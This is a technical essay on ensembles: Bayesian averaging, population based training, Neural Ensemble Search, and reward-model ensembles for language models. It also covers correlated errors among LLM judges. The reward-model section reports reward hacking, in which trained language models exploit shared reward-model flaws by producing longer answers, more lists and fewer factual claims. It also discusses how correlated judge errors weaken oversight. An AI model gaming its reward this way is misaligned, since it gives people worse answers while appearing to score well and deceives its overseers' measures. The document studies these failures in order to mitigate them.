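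*Stacking* does take the other models into account, because it chooses the shares that make the combined prediction score best on data held out from training. *Bayesian Aggregation* (Yao, 2019) compares two widely used ways to combine predictions, Bayesian model averaging and a Bayesian version of stacking. Jordahn and colleagues found nearly equal shares with stacking for their photograph classifiers, which seem to have been more like Minka's circles than like the four models of a coin that always lands heads.

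### Turning shares into copies

*Resampling* turns shares into whole numbers of copies. An engineer draws four new members from the old ones, with replacement, using the shares as probabilities, and gives the new members equal weight. On average, a model with share w gets 4w copies. The expected prediction is the same as the prediction before resampling, but the actual prediction after any one resampling can differ.

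After ten heads, the chance that all four draws give the 0.8 model is 0.946⁴, or about 80%. The chance that three give the 0.8 model and one gives the 0.6 model is 18%. The other two models almost certainly disappear.

Before resampling, those models still had small shares that could grow again. Suppose the coin changes and the next ten tosses all land tails. Under reweighting, the 0.6 and 0.4 models recover to about 49% each, the prediction returns to 0.5, and the effective number rises from 1.1 to about 2.1. A population of four copies of the 0.8 model keeps predicting heads with probability 0.8. Its members all have identical records, so Bayes' rule leaves their weights unchanged.

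Resampling earlier preserves more variety on average but risks losing the best model by chance. If the engineer resamples after only one toss, the best model has a 40% share, and the chance that none of the four draws picks it is 0.6⁴, or 13%. The chance that all four models survive is about 6%. Biologists call such random changes in a population's make-up *drift*. Under Bayes' rule, the data alone determine how the shares change, with no random draws, so the correspondence with selection is exact only for an infinitely large population.

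### Copies that change

With four copies of the 0.8 model, the variance is zero, so further selection gains nothing. If the engineer then alters the copies at random, and two end up giving heads a probability of 0.9 and two give it 0.7, the average is still 0.8 but the variance is 0.01. If the coin lands heads again, reweighting raises the prediction by 0.01/0.8 to 0.8125. No set of shares for the original four models could produce a prediction this high, and the next resampling can copy the 0.9 models.

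The alterations could also lower the average. If they produced two models at 0.88 and two at 0.68, it would fall to 0.78, and the next update would raise it only to 0.793. Iacovacci (2026), in *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference*, separates the effects of selection and mutation for biological populations with fixed fitnesses. The change in mean fitness is the variance divided by the mean, as before, plus a term for the average effect of mutations. When most mutations are harmful, the second term is negative and can cancel or exceed the gain from selection.

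Reweighting doesn't need mutation if the better models are already in the population. A Bayesian who starts by treating every probability of heads from 0 to 1 as equally likely will, after ten heads in a row, give the next toss an 11/12 chance of heads, or about 0.917. Shalizi's more extreme example is a random sequence of 0s and 1s in which the 1s always come in blocks of even length. Each hypothesis predicts the next digit from a limited number of earlier ones. None can describe the sequence exactly, but a longer memory always allows a better approximation. Every hypothesis eventually loses its weight to better ones, yet the weighted predictions converge to the true probabilities because the starting population is infinite. An ensemble of five networks contains few alternatives, so without further training or mutation it would soon run out of better ones.

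Iacovacci argues against treating evolution as Bayesian learning because the two correspond under selection alone, but not when mutation is included. He also stresses that the correspondence holds in only one direction. Bayesian updating follows the replicator equation, but so do many processes that involve no inference. For example, four savings accounts with different interest rates change their shares of the total in the same way.

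Both points seem right, but the first weakens the correspondence less than it may appear to. Iacovacci divides each generation into a selection step, which he treats as an exact Bayesian update, followed by a mutation step, which moves some of each type's share to other types. He also reports a 2017 result by Akyıldız that the two steps together, with mutation first, match a standard calculation for a *hidden Markov model*, which describes something that changes unseen between observations.

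Selection with mutation can still be Bayesian inference if the coin's bias really drifts in the way the mutations do. Before each toss, a Bayesian spreads some probability from each possible bias to its neighbours, because the bias may have moved, and then updates on the result. If the bias is fixed, no evidence justifies moving probability from 0.8 to 0.9 before the toss. The engineer who alters copies of the 0.8 model is then searching for a better model, and the resulting shares are not a posterior over the original four models.

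Iacovacci proposes treating each mutation as a small experiment, with the parent as the control. This fits copying with further change quite well. A copy altered from 0.8 to 0.9 differs from its parent in one respect, so the difference in their scores measures the effect of that alteration. Comparing two networks trained from separate starts doesn't isolate the effect of a single change, because all their weights differ.

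The *Price equation*, which divides any change in a population's average into two parts, makes it possible to compare the arrangements without deciding whether evolution is a kind of learning. If q_i is the share of member i and θ_i is some number that describes it, then

change in average = Σ Δq_i θ_i + Σ q_i′ Δθ_i,

where Δ marks a change and q_i′ is the new share. The first sum comes from changes in the shares and the second from changes in the members themselves. In the first coin update, the first sum is 0.1 and the second is zero. Resampling also affects only the first sum. During the training of a deep ensemble, the first sum is zero at every step, and all the improvement comes from the second.

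Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, uses this equation to express natural selection, Bayesian updating and gradient descent in one general form. He presents that form as a mathematical structure, not an empirical hypothesis. Two processes can therefore share it and still behave very differently, so sharing it is no reason to expect an ensemble to acquire the traits that selection favours.

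Copying with further change can make both sums positive. In the coin example, the alterations left the average at 0.8, and the whole gain came from selection. But a copied neural network usually keeps training, which improves it whether or not anyone selects it. A better final score is therefore weak evidence that copying helped, unless the copied networks are compared with networks that had the same amount of training without copying.

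## Population based training and evolved ensembles

Engineers sometimes copy successful networks during training. In *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017) compared this with training the same number of networks for just as long without copying, and copying gave better results on most tasks. But they kept only the best network at the end and never averaged the networks' predictions. Neural Ensemble Search, a later method that breeds network designs, does average predictions. Its networks disagreed about as much as those from a similar search without breeding, probably in part because each was still trained from its own random starting point.

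### One round of copying

Population based training (PBT) tunes *hyperparameters*, the settings that gradient descent doesn't change, such as the step size η. Each member starts with random weights and randomly drawn hyperparameters, then goes through the same cycle many times:

1. The member trains by ordinary gradient descent, for example for 2,000 steps.
2. The program gives it a score.
3. If the score is in the bottom 20% of the population, the program picks a member at random from the top 20% and copies its weights and hyperparameters over those of the weak member.
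4. The program multiplies each copied hyperparameter by 0.8 or 1.2, chosen at random, and training resumes.

Members don't have to wait for one another. In some tests, Jaderberg and colleagues used a more cautious rule. They compared a member with another chosen at random, and the member copied the other only if the other's last ten scores were significantly higher than its own.

Population based training copies networks and then changes the copies further, and it meets all three of Lewontin's conditions. Unlike an animal's offspring, each copy receives everything its parent has learned.

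The score in step 2 can differ from the training loss because it is only used to rank the members, so it doesn't need the usable gradient that gradient descent requires. For English-to-German translation, Jaderberg and colleagues selected networks by BLEU, a measure of how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one. Training can't usually optimise BLEU directly. PBT raised the test-set score to 22.65, from 22.30 for a baseline that engineers had already tuned heavily.

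They also trained image generators and selected them by the Inception score, which rates the images with a separate classifier. They used one classifier for selection and another for the final test, to avoid selecting directly on the measure they planned to report. The final score rose from 6.45 to 6.89.

In a deep ensemble, a flawed loss can affect each member through its gradients. PBT adds selection, so a flawed selection score can also determine which members get copied, even if no gradient depends on that score.

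### Two members and one hill

A toy problem in the same paper shows how copying can combine the progress of two members. The aim is to maximise

Q(θ) = 1.2 − (θ₀² + θ₁²),

which has its peak of 1.2 at (0, 0). The program can calculate Q to score a member, but it has to train with the gradient of a different function,

Q̂(θ) = 1.2 − (h₀θ₀² + h₁θ₁²),

where h₀ and h₁ are hyperparameters. Both members start at (0.9, 0.9), where Q is −0.42. One has h = (1, 0), so training moves θ₀ to zero and leaves θ₁ at 0.9. The other has h = (0, 1) and does the opposite. Without copying, each ends with Q = 0.39.

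Under PBT, the weaker member copies the stronger one's position every four steps and slightly changes its direction of travel, and the population reaches the peak. Jaderberg and colleagues found that most of the gain came from copying and only a little from the changes of direction.

A simplified version shows why copying alone is enough. Suppose four steps halve the coordinate a member is working on, and a member keeps its own hyperparameters when it copies a position.

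| Stage | Member A | Q | Member B | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0.9, 0.9) | −0.42 | (0.9, 0.9) | −0.42 |
| After 4 steps | (0.45, 0.9) | 0.19 | (0.9, 0.45) | 0.19 |
| B copies A | (0.45, 0.9) | 0.19 | (0.45, 0.9) | 0.19 |
| After 8 steps | (0.225, 0.9) | 0.34 | (0.45, 0.45) | 0.80 |
| A copies B | (0.45, 0.45) | 0.80 | (0.45, 0.45) | 0.80 |
| After 12 steps | (0.225, 0.45) | 0.95 | (0.45, 0.225) | 0.95 |

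If B had also copied A's hyperparameters without changing them, both members would have worked on θ₀ and stopped at 0.39.

Averaging helps here too. The two independent members finish at (0, 0.9) and (0.9, 0). Their average is (0.45, 0.45), where Q is 0.795. By the squared-error identity, this equals the members' 0.39 plus the variance of their positions, 0.405. But averaging combines the members' progress only once, at the end, while copying combines it repeatedly.

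The example is kind to both methods because there is only one peak, whereas the loss of a real network has many low points.

### Copying against independent runs

For the control runs, Jaderberg and colleagues trained the same number of members with randomly drawn hyperparameters and no copying. The table shows the best member's score as a percentage of human performance, averaged over the levels or games.

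| Task | Members | Without copying | With copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Lab, 15 levels in 3D worlds | 40 | 93% | 106% |
| Atari, 4 games | 80 | 147% | 181% |
| StarCraft II, 6 mini-games | 30 | 36% | 39% |

These gains could come from finding better hyperparameters, from changing them during training, or from spreading good weights. In games, some of the benefit comes from spreading lucky discoveries. An agent that happens to explore the right part of a maze gets copied, and its copies start with what it learned there.

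Jaderberg and colleagues tested parts of PBT separately, using populations of 20 on four DeepMind Lab levels. One version copied only weights, and another copied and changed only hyperparameters.

| Level | Independent | Weights only | Hyperparameters only | Full PBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-match | 42.6 | 56.0 | 14.5 | 53.2 |
| Water maze | 27.9 | 34.6 | 33.2 | 36.8 |
| Horseshoe colour | 77.4 | 56.3 | 44.2 | 87.5 |
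| Random-goal maze | 82.2 | 74.2 | 81.5 | 96.1 |
| Mean | 57.5 | 55.3 | 43.4 | 68.4 |

The paper's text reports some improvement from copying weights alone, but the mean score is slightly lower than for independent runs. The claim holds if we divide each score by the independent score for the same level and average the four ratios, which gives 1.05. The evidence for an improvement is weak because the direction of the effect depends on how we average four numbers. Full PBT does better with either method. The toy problem, where copying positions produced nearly all the improvement, doesn't seem to be a good guide to these levels.

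### Copying weights alone in language models

Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test of copying weights in *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*. They trained eight learners from the same language model, Qwen3.5-4B, on logic puzzles. A program checked the learners' answers, and training made successful attempts more likely.

Their copying rule is stricter than the original, because scores on a small validation set are noisy and frequent copying reduces diversity. The rule applies only to learners in the bottom quarter. If a learner trails the best one by more than a first threshold, the program changes its hyperparameters but keeps its weights. The program replaces the weights only if the learner trails by more than a second, larger threshold. The new weights come from one of the current leaders or from an earlier saved state that scored at least as well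 as the best learner. The program also compares learners at equal running time, so that a learner doesn't rank higher just because it has trained for longer.

In one version of the experiment, all eight learners kept the same hyperparameters throughout and differed only in their random seeds, so the method could only copy weights and the optimiser's internal state between learners. The table gives test accuracy over the last fifth of training, for a carefully tuned starting configuration and for a deliberately poor one. The best and worst learners are those with the highest and lowest validation scores.

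| Method | Tuned: mean | Best | Worst | Poor: mean | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 75.40% | 78.00% | 73.03% | 40.87% | 45.86% | 26.70% |
| Copying only | 77.73% | 77.76% | 77.54% | 70.07% | 70.47% | 69.68% |
| Copying and changed hyperparameters | 77.59% | 78.12% | 77.03% | 76.40% | 76.74% | 75.79% |

With tuned settings, copying raised the mean by 2.3 points but didn't raise the best score. It brought the other learners close to the level of the best one, shrinking the gap between best and worst from 5.0 points to 0.2. With poor settings, the benefit was much larger. Independent learners improved at first and then got much worse, whereas copying let the population restart from learners that were still doing well. Changing the hyperparameters then added another six points.

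The comparison is less precise than eight learners on each side might suggest. When learners copy one another, they also copy the effects of chance, so eight of them provide much less evidence than eight independent runs. Nearly equal scores also don't prove that the learners gave the same answers. Eight learners that each solve 78% of the puzzles could fail on different ones, although recent common descent makes that less likely.

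Better hyperparameters explain only part of the gain. On a mixture of mathematics, science and programming tasks, Xu and colleagues combined the final settings of a population trained with weight copying into one configuration and used it to train eight new independent learners. These did better than the original independent learners but worse than the population with copying. Jaderberg and colleagues had found the same on DeepMind Lab. This test alone doesn't prove that copying weights was necessary, because a fixed configuration can't reproduce settings that change during training. Xu and colleagues also ran a version that changed hyperparameters during training without copying weights, and they conclude from both tests that passing on successful weights matters.

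### Everyone descends from one member

Jaderberg and colleagues drew family trees for a population of Atari agents and a population of image generators. In both, every final member descended from a single initial member, though some of the other lines lasted a long time before dying out.

In population based training, all members would eventually descend from a single random start even if the scores were meaningless. Copying one member over another can end a lineage, and no new lineages can begin because changes to hyperparameters only modify existing members. A single common ancestor therefore does not prove that its random start was the best.

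Small populations lose lineages faster. With five members, a common size for a deep ensemble, the bottom 20% and the top 20% are one member each. The best member overwrites the worst in each round, so four rounds could leave only one lineage.

Jaderberg and colleagues found that PBT gave more variable and sometimes worse results with ten or fewer members. With ten members on Atari, PBT had a lower mean score than independent runs in two of the four games, including Amidar (1,511 against 1,742). With 80 members, it had a higher mean score in all four, including Amidar (3,018 against 2,055). They explain that PBT is greedy and can get stuck when a population has too little variety.

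Parker-Holder, Desai and colleagues (2021), in *Tuning Mixed Input Hyperparameters on the Fly for Efficient Population Based AutoRL*, argue that changing hyperparameters at random requires many members to find good values. They instead fit a statistical model to the results so far and use it to choose the next settings. But Xu and colleagues succeeded with only eight learners while changing hyperparameters at random, so a small population isn't always a problem. Their stricter copying rule may have helped, as may starting from an already capable model.

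There is less theory about small populations. *Two-Time-Scale Learning Dynamics* (2026) describes PBT as the continuous movement of a very large population, with an example of 500 networks, and leaves the effects of finite size, such as the random loss of lineages, for later work.

### Selecting too early

PBT ranks members by their current score, which can be a poor predictor of their final score. The step size is the standard example. Large steps make a network's weights jump around a low point of the loss without settling into it. Reducing the step size improves the score almost at once, but reducing it too early keeps the weights from moving far enough to find a better solution.

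In *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training*, Dalibard and Jaderberg (2021) tested this on ImageNet with populations of 50 networks. PBT reduced the step size from the start, because members with smaller steps immediately scored better and got copied. Dalibard and Jaderberg then trained new networks from scratch with the sequence of step sizes that PBT had found. These reached 71.7% accuracy, compared with 76.6% for a sequence that engineers had tuned by hand. Since these networks inherited no weights, the poor result came from the sequence of step sizes.

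Their remedy, FIRE PBT, divides the population into groups. Members of the first group compete on current accuracy, as before. To score a member of another group, the program copies its weights and trains the copy with the hyperparameters of the best member in the next group. The faster the copy improves, the higher the original member scores. A network with large steps can therefore score well despite low current accuracy if it improves quickly once the steps get smaller. Hyperparameter sequences found this way gave 76.5% accuracy.

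FIRE PBT matched the hand-tuned sequence but did not beat it. It also assumes that, of two networks with similar scores and similar hyperparameters, the one that is improving faster will finish ahead. Deep ensembles don't need this assumption, because they don't replace slow-improving networks partway through training.

### Breeding designs and averaging the results

PBT copies weights and doesn't average the networks' predictions. In *Neural Ensemble Search for Uncertainty Estimation and Dataset Shift*, Zaidi, Zela and colleagues (2021) instead evolve architectures, the designs that specify a network's layers and connections. Their method trains every network from new random weights, then averages the predictions of a chosen set.

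The evolved version starts with 50 random architectures and trains a network for each. To choose a parent, the program assembles an ensemble of ten from the current population, each time adding the network that most reduces the ensemble's loss on held-out data. It picks one of the ten at random and makes a single change to its architecture, such as replacing one operation with another. Then it trains the new network, adds it to the population and removes the oldest member, whatever its score.

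On the CIFAR datasets, this continues until the program has trained 400 networks. It then chooses the final ensemble from all 400, including those it removed from the population, and averages the chosen networks' outputs with equal weight.

This is differential reproduction without copying weights. Fitness here is also frequency-dependent, because a network that makes the same predictions as another does little to reduce the ensemble's loss.

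The random-search version draws all its architectures independently but chooses the final ensemble in the same way as the evolved version, so comparing the two isolates the effect of breeding. The plain deep ensembles train one architecture from ten random starts. The table compares ensembles of ten on undistorted images. Disagreement is Fort and colleagues' measure, which accounts for error rates, averaged over pairs of members.

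| Ensemble | CIFAR-10 error | Disagreement | CIFAR-100 error | Disagreement | Tiny ImageNet error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble, architecture from random search | 10.8% | 0.823 | 33.2% | 0.831 | 37.5% | 0.742 |
| Deep ensemble, DARTS architecture | 10.0% | 0.932 | 30.9% | 0.935 | 39.1% | 0.749 |
| Deep ensemble, AmoebaNet architecture | 9.7% | 0.947 | 31.6% | 0.946 | 38.5% | 0.737 |
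| Neural Ensemble Search, random | 9.4% | 0.948 | 30.7% | 0.934 | 37.4% | 0.772 |
| Neural Ensemble Search, evolved | 9.4% | 0.943 | 30.4% | 0.943 | 37.0% | 0.768 |

Breeding did not measurably reduce diversity. The differences in disagreement between the evolved and random versions are small, go in both directions, and lie within the margins of error. Breeding didn't clearly reduce the error rate either, though the evolved version usually had a better negative log-likelihood (NLL). On another set of architectures, the evolved version reached a given loss 6.6 times faster than random search.

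Zaidi and colleagues conclude that their ensembles tend to be more diverse than deep ensembles. The table supports this on Tiny ImageNet, but on the CIFAR datasets the members of the AmoebaNet ensemble disagreed with each other as much as those of the evolved ensemble. Their other measure of diversity is the loss we would get by using, for each image, whichever member gave the true label the highest probability. The evolved ensemble had a lower loss on all three datasets (0.088 against 0.103 for AmoebaNet on CIFAR-10). But this loss also falls when the individual members are better, and the AmoebaNet members were worse on average.

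The best architecture doesn't always make the best ensemble. Zaidi and colleagues had access to trained networks for all 15,625 architectures in one set, so they could build a deep ensemble from the architecture with the lowest validation loss. With three members, this ensemble had an error of 26.4% on CIFAR-100, compared with 23.5% for the evolved ensemble. On CIFAR-10, however, the deep ensemble had the lower error, 7.2% compared with 7.6%.

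### Choosing members without breeding them

The final choice of members is a form of culling, and it could explain the whole improvement over deep ensembles. To test this, Zaidi and colleagues trained 200 networks on Tiny ImageNet with the same architecture but different random initializations, then chose an ensemble from them in the same way.

Selecting ensemble members from among random starts beat a deep ensemble with unselected members, so selection can help without copying. It did not do as well as an evolved search of the same size, which suggests that varied architectures helped too. Choosing members for their contribution to the ensemble worked at least as well as every other selection rule tested, including choosing those with the best individual scores.

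The supplement to the 2020 preprint of *Neural Ensemble Search* shows a problem with selecting by individual score. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothing, the researchers chose the architecture whose network had the lowest loss and retrained it from new random starts. The new networks were worse because the original's low loss was partly due to a lucky start. A child in Neural Ensemble Search loses this advantage because it inherits only its parent's architecture. A copy in PBT also inherits the weights, which preserves any benefit of a lucky start but makes its predictions identical to its parent's at first.

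Evolving the ensemble did little to improve calibration on the same dataset. With five members, the evolved and random versions both had an ECE of 0.005, and the deep ensembles had 0.005 or 0.006. The evolved ensemble had a slightly lower error rate, 7.1% compared with 7.4–7.7%.

The differences were larger on distorted images, where Neural Ensemble Search reduced ECE on CIFAR-10 by up to 40%. Some of that advantage comes from using distorted held-out images to choose the final ensemble members, though the types of distortion differed from those in the test. The DARTS and AmoebaNet designs, by contrast, came from earlier work that did not account for distortion.

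These results don't show that selection is generally harmless to diversity. Neural Ensemble Search protects diversity in ways that PBT doesn't. It gives every child new random weights, favours parents that complement the rest, and keeps removed networks available for the final ensemble. Even so, networks whose architectures differed by one change made similar predictions, so a longer search from fewer ancestors might have reduced diversity.

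### Diversity in evolving populations

Recent measurements suggest that evolving populations become more uniform. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) followed four kinds of population through a series of control tasks, such as balancing a pole. One used PBT, one used an evolution strategy, and two used genetic algorithms, which change the weights at random instead of using gradients. It measured how often members of each population would choose different actions in the same situation.

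This disagreement fell during the first task and stayed low in every population except one, a genetic algorithm that also rewarded members for behaving differently from the others. On the simpler control tasks, its members disagreed in 25–44% of situations, compared with 8–23% for the ordinary genetic algorithm. Copying may not be the only cause of the decline, since agents that learn separately can also settle on the same good actions. Diversity also did not explain which populations were stable, as the evolution strategy's stability did not come from being more diverse than PBT.

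*Virtual neural networks* (2026) tried replacing weak members of an ensemble whose networks are all parts of one larger network. Every 200 passes through the training data, the program replaced the two members with the highest training loss. This did not improve the ensemble, and the paper suggests that the weaker members had been contributing something useful. The experiment tests removal more than copying, because the replacements were not necessarily copies of better members.

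### The average nobody seems to have tested

There seems to be no published test of how well calibrated a copied population's averaged predictions are. The results so far suggest that copying improves the average member but probably also makes the members more alike, which reduces the gain from averaging.

Copying can improve the mean member but reduce the variance between members, and either effect could be larger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that independent members have a mean Brier score of 0.20 and their probabilities have a variance of 0.05. Their average scores 0.15. If copying improves the mean member to 0.17 but reduces the variance to 0.01, the average scores 0.16, which is slightly worse. If copying improves the mean member to 0.15 with the same reduction in variance, the average scores 0.14, which is slightly better. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, copying would have been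 much more likely to produce the better ensemble with the poor settings than with the tuned ones, where it gained only 2.3 points.

The selection score also affects calibration. If it counts only correct answers, an overconfident member and a well-calibrated one with the same accuracy are equally likely to be copied. Selecting by negative log-likelihood (NLL) would penalise the overconfidence.

A fair test would train two populations with the same size, hyperparameters and computation, and copy members in only one of them. It would then compare the NLL and ECE of the two averages and of the individual members. A third group could combine the methods by dividing 40 networks into five populations of eight, copying only within each population, and averaging the five winners. The winners would descend from five different random starts, but populations of eight may be small enough to have the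 problem that Jaderberg and colleagues found.

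## Ensembles of reward models: which errors averaging removes

A language model trained against the average of several reward models can still exploit the errors they share, even if engineers trained every reward model separately and never copied any of them.

### How training exploits a reward model

No formula can score how helpful an answer is, so engineers train a network to predict which answers people prefer. People compare two answers to the same prompt, and the network, called a *reward model*, learns to give the preferred answer a higher number. If the rewards are r₁ and r₂, the predicted probability that people prefer the first answer is

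1 / (1 + exp(r₂ − r₁)).

A reward difference of 1 between two responses corresponds to a 73% chance that the higher-scoring one is preferred. The training loss is the negative log-likelihood of the choices people made.

Engineers then use the rewards to get better answers from a language model. In *best-of-K sampling*, the language model writes K answers and a program keeps the one with the highest reward. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model's weights so that high-reward answers become more likely, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

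Both methods also favour answers that the reward model overrates. If people slightly preferred longer summaries, the reward model may give very high rewards to extremely long ones, which were rare in its training data. This leads to reward hacking, in which the language model scores well by exploiting flaws in the reward. The usual sign is *overoptimization*, in which the reward keeps rising while answer quality, measured another way, improves at first and then falls.

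### Five reward models in place of one

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of ensembles as a remedy in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a large reward model with 7 billion weights as the standard of true quality. They used its choices between pairs of answers as training labels for much smaller reward models.

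The five members of each ensemble started from the same pretrained language model and learned from the same labels. They differed only in the random initial weights of the final scoring layer and in the order of the data. In some tests, Coste and colleagues flipped 25% of the labels, because human annotators disagree at least that often.

The study compared three rules for combining the members' rewards. The mean rule takes the average, and the worst-case rule takes the lowest reward. The variance-penalised rule takes the average minus λ times the variance of the five rewards, where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

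Suppose all five members score a good answer 0.6 but score a bad one 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 3.0. The bad answer's mean reward is 0.76, so the mean rule ranks it higher. The worst-case rule gives it 0.1 and the variance-penalised rule, with λ = 0.5, gives it 0.13, so both rank the good answer higher. But if all five score the bad answer 0.9, all three rules rank it higher.

In best-of-K sampling with up to 12,500 answers per prompt, only the mean rule, of the three, led to overoptimization when the labels were noisy. All three rules improved the final quality score over a single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

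In reinforcement learning, the worst-case and variance-penalised rules reduced overoptimization but prevented it only when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the original model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably worsened the final result.

The design favoured ensembles in one respect. Random label flips follow no pattern, so networks with different starts probably learn different errors from them. Human preferences also contain consistent tendencies that random flips don't reproduce, such as a liking for longer answers, and every member can learn these.

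### Different pretraining, the same exploits

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preference data for two of their three tasks and reached a less optimistic conclusion. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and then fine-tuned each one five times for each task, which gave them 25 reward models per task and size.

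On familiar data, the 25 reward models were almost equally accurate, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. But when choosing among 16 new answers to the same prompt, two models with different pretraining disagreed more than half the time.

Eisenstein and colleagues then built two types of five-member ensemble. In one, the members had different pretraining seeds. In the other, they shared their pretraining and differed only in their fine-tuning seeds, as in Coste and colleagues' ensembles. Sharing early training limits diversity, as it did in Lion and colleagues' branched networks.

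The table shows results for summaries of Reddit posts, using best-of-K sampling and the largest reward models in the ensembles, which have 3 billion weights. The win rate is how often the resulting summary beat one from the original language model.

| Reward | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Average single reward model | 85.3% |
| Five members with different fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% |
| Five members with different pretraining seeds | 90% |

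An even larger reward model judged which summary was better. It was trained on the same preference data, so it may have shared some of the ensemble's errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with a language model as the judge. Ensembles still did better than single reward models, but the language model's judgments showed more reward hacking during reinforcement learning than the larger reward model's had.

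Some exploits persisted under every form of averaging. In the helpfulness data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers were lists. After reinforcement learning against the ensemble with different pretraining seeds, roughly 50% of the model's answers were. In the summarization task, the average summary doubled in length. When the reward measured factual consistency, the summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a summary that makes fewer claims can contain fewer errors.

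All the members gave higher rewards to answers with these changes. Conservative rules, such as taking the lowest reward, cannot help when all five rewards are high. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training pushes answers far from the preference data, where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Later work supports this explanation. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, estimated which tokens could come next in the answers used to train a reward model. They sorted new answers by whether every token fell within that range. The reward model identified the better of two answers 75.91% of the time when the answers stayed within the range, but only 58.10% when they did not. Guessing would give 50%. As reinforcement learning continued, a growing share of answers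 contained tokens outside the range. Their remedy penalises those tokens directly, without relying on disagreement between reward models.

The same failure has occurred with language models as the evaluators. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a language model on school mathematics problems, using the judgements of several evaluators as the reward. Using several made the reward smoother than using one. Late in training, however, the reward kept rising while the share of correct answers fell, as also happened with a single evaluator.

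Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, retested the three rules of Coste and colleagues with ensembles of four and compared them with one merged reward model. To build the merged model, they copied parts of a single network into eight "experts", trained the experts together, and merged their weights back into one network. The copying didn't depend on any score, so no selection took place. The merged model generally led to better answers than the ensembles did, though quality still declined after its peak. The large reward model used to measure quality was trained on the same preference data, so it might not have detected every shared error. The best merged model predicted only 58–61% of human preferences correctly on three test sets.

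*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) is more favourable to ensembles. It proves that if a reward model is close enough to the true reward, improvements against one carry over to the other. It also derives how quickly averaging reward models from different training runs reduces reward hacking. More runs bring the average closer to the mean of all the reward models the training procedure could produce, but if that mean overrates lists, adding runs will not correct it.

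### How many independent members is an ensemble worth?

A short calculation shows how much correlated errors limit an ensemble. Treat each member's reward for an answer as the answer's true quality plus an error. Suppose that across the possible answers to a prompt, each of J members has errors with mean zero and variance σ², and that any two members' errors have correlation ρ. (J is the number of members, written M in earlier formulas.)

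The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances. Here there are J variances of σ² and J(J − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing the sum by J to get the average divides its variance by J²:

Var(average error) = (1/J²) [Jσ² + J(J − 1)ρσ²] = σ² (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

The first term shrinks as members are added, but the second approaches ρσ². If the errors were independent, the variance would be σ²/J. The *effective size* is the number of independent members that would give the same variance as the correlated ones:

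J_eff = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ).

| Correlation ρ | 5 members | 20 members | 100 members | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 3.57 | 6.90 | 9.17 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.67 | 1.90 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.09 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |

If the errors of reward models have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, averaging a hundred models reduces error variance slightly less than averaging two independent ones. For a correlation of ρ, the equivalent number of independent models can't exceed 1/ρ, so lowering the correlation soon matters more than adding members.

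Unlike the effective number of models in the coin example, effective size can be small even when every member has an equal share.

### How correlated the errors of language models are

Engineers often use finished language models as judges, so the correlation between these models' errors matters in practice. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured this correlation for nine models from seven families. The models decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. The majority choice of 100 people counted as the correct answer.

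On 1,000 items from one dataset, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, which makes nine judges statistically equivalent to about 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When all nine gave the same answer, that answer was wrong about 9% of the time.

The judges' majority vote was right on 72.0% of items. Kohli estimated that independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. Better voting methods closed at most 11% of this gap, even with access to the correct answers. The best single judge did about as well as the panel on this dataset and better on two others, though engineers would have to know in advance which judge was best.

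Some of the gap may come from ambiguous items, on which the judges and the human majority can reasonably differ. Kohli allowed for this by grouping items according to how much the people disagreed. With ten groups, this explained only 13.5% of the gap.

Larger comparisons from 2025 found the same tendency. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards to count how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong.

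| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

The chance figures assume that all wrong options are equally tempting, which is rarely true. Some of the agreement may therefore come from misleading questions. The cause makes little difference for a panel of judges, because a vote can't correct a wrong answer that most members give.

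Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more on their errors. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and architecture. Using one model's answers as the answer key inflated the scores of models less accurate than that model, because the mistakes they shared with it counted as correct.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, looked at the link with accuracy more closely. They measured how far agreement exceeded what the models' accuracy alone would produce:

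similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

The expected agreement is how often two models of the same accuracy would agree if their mistakes were independent. It is 81.1% for the two networks described earlier, which were each right on 90% of images with ten possible labels. If they actually agreed on 90% of images, their similarity would be about 0.47. The full measure also uses the probabilities that the models assign to each answer.

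Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in the same group from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy. The increase was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and harder questions did not seem to explain it.

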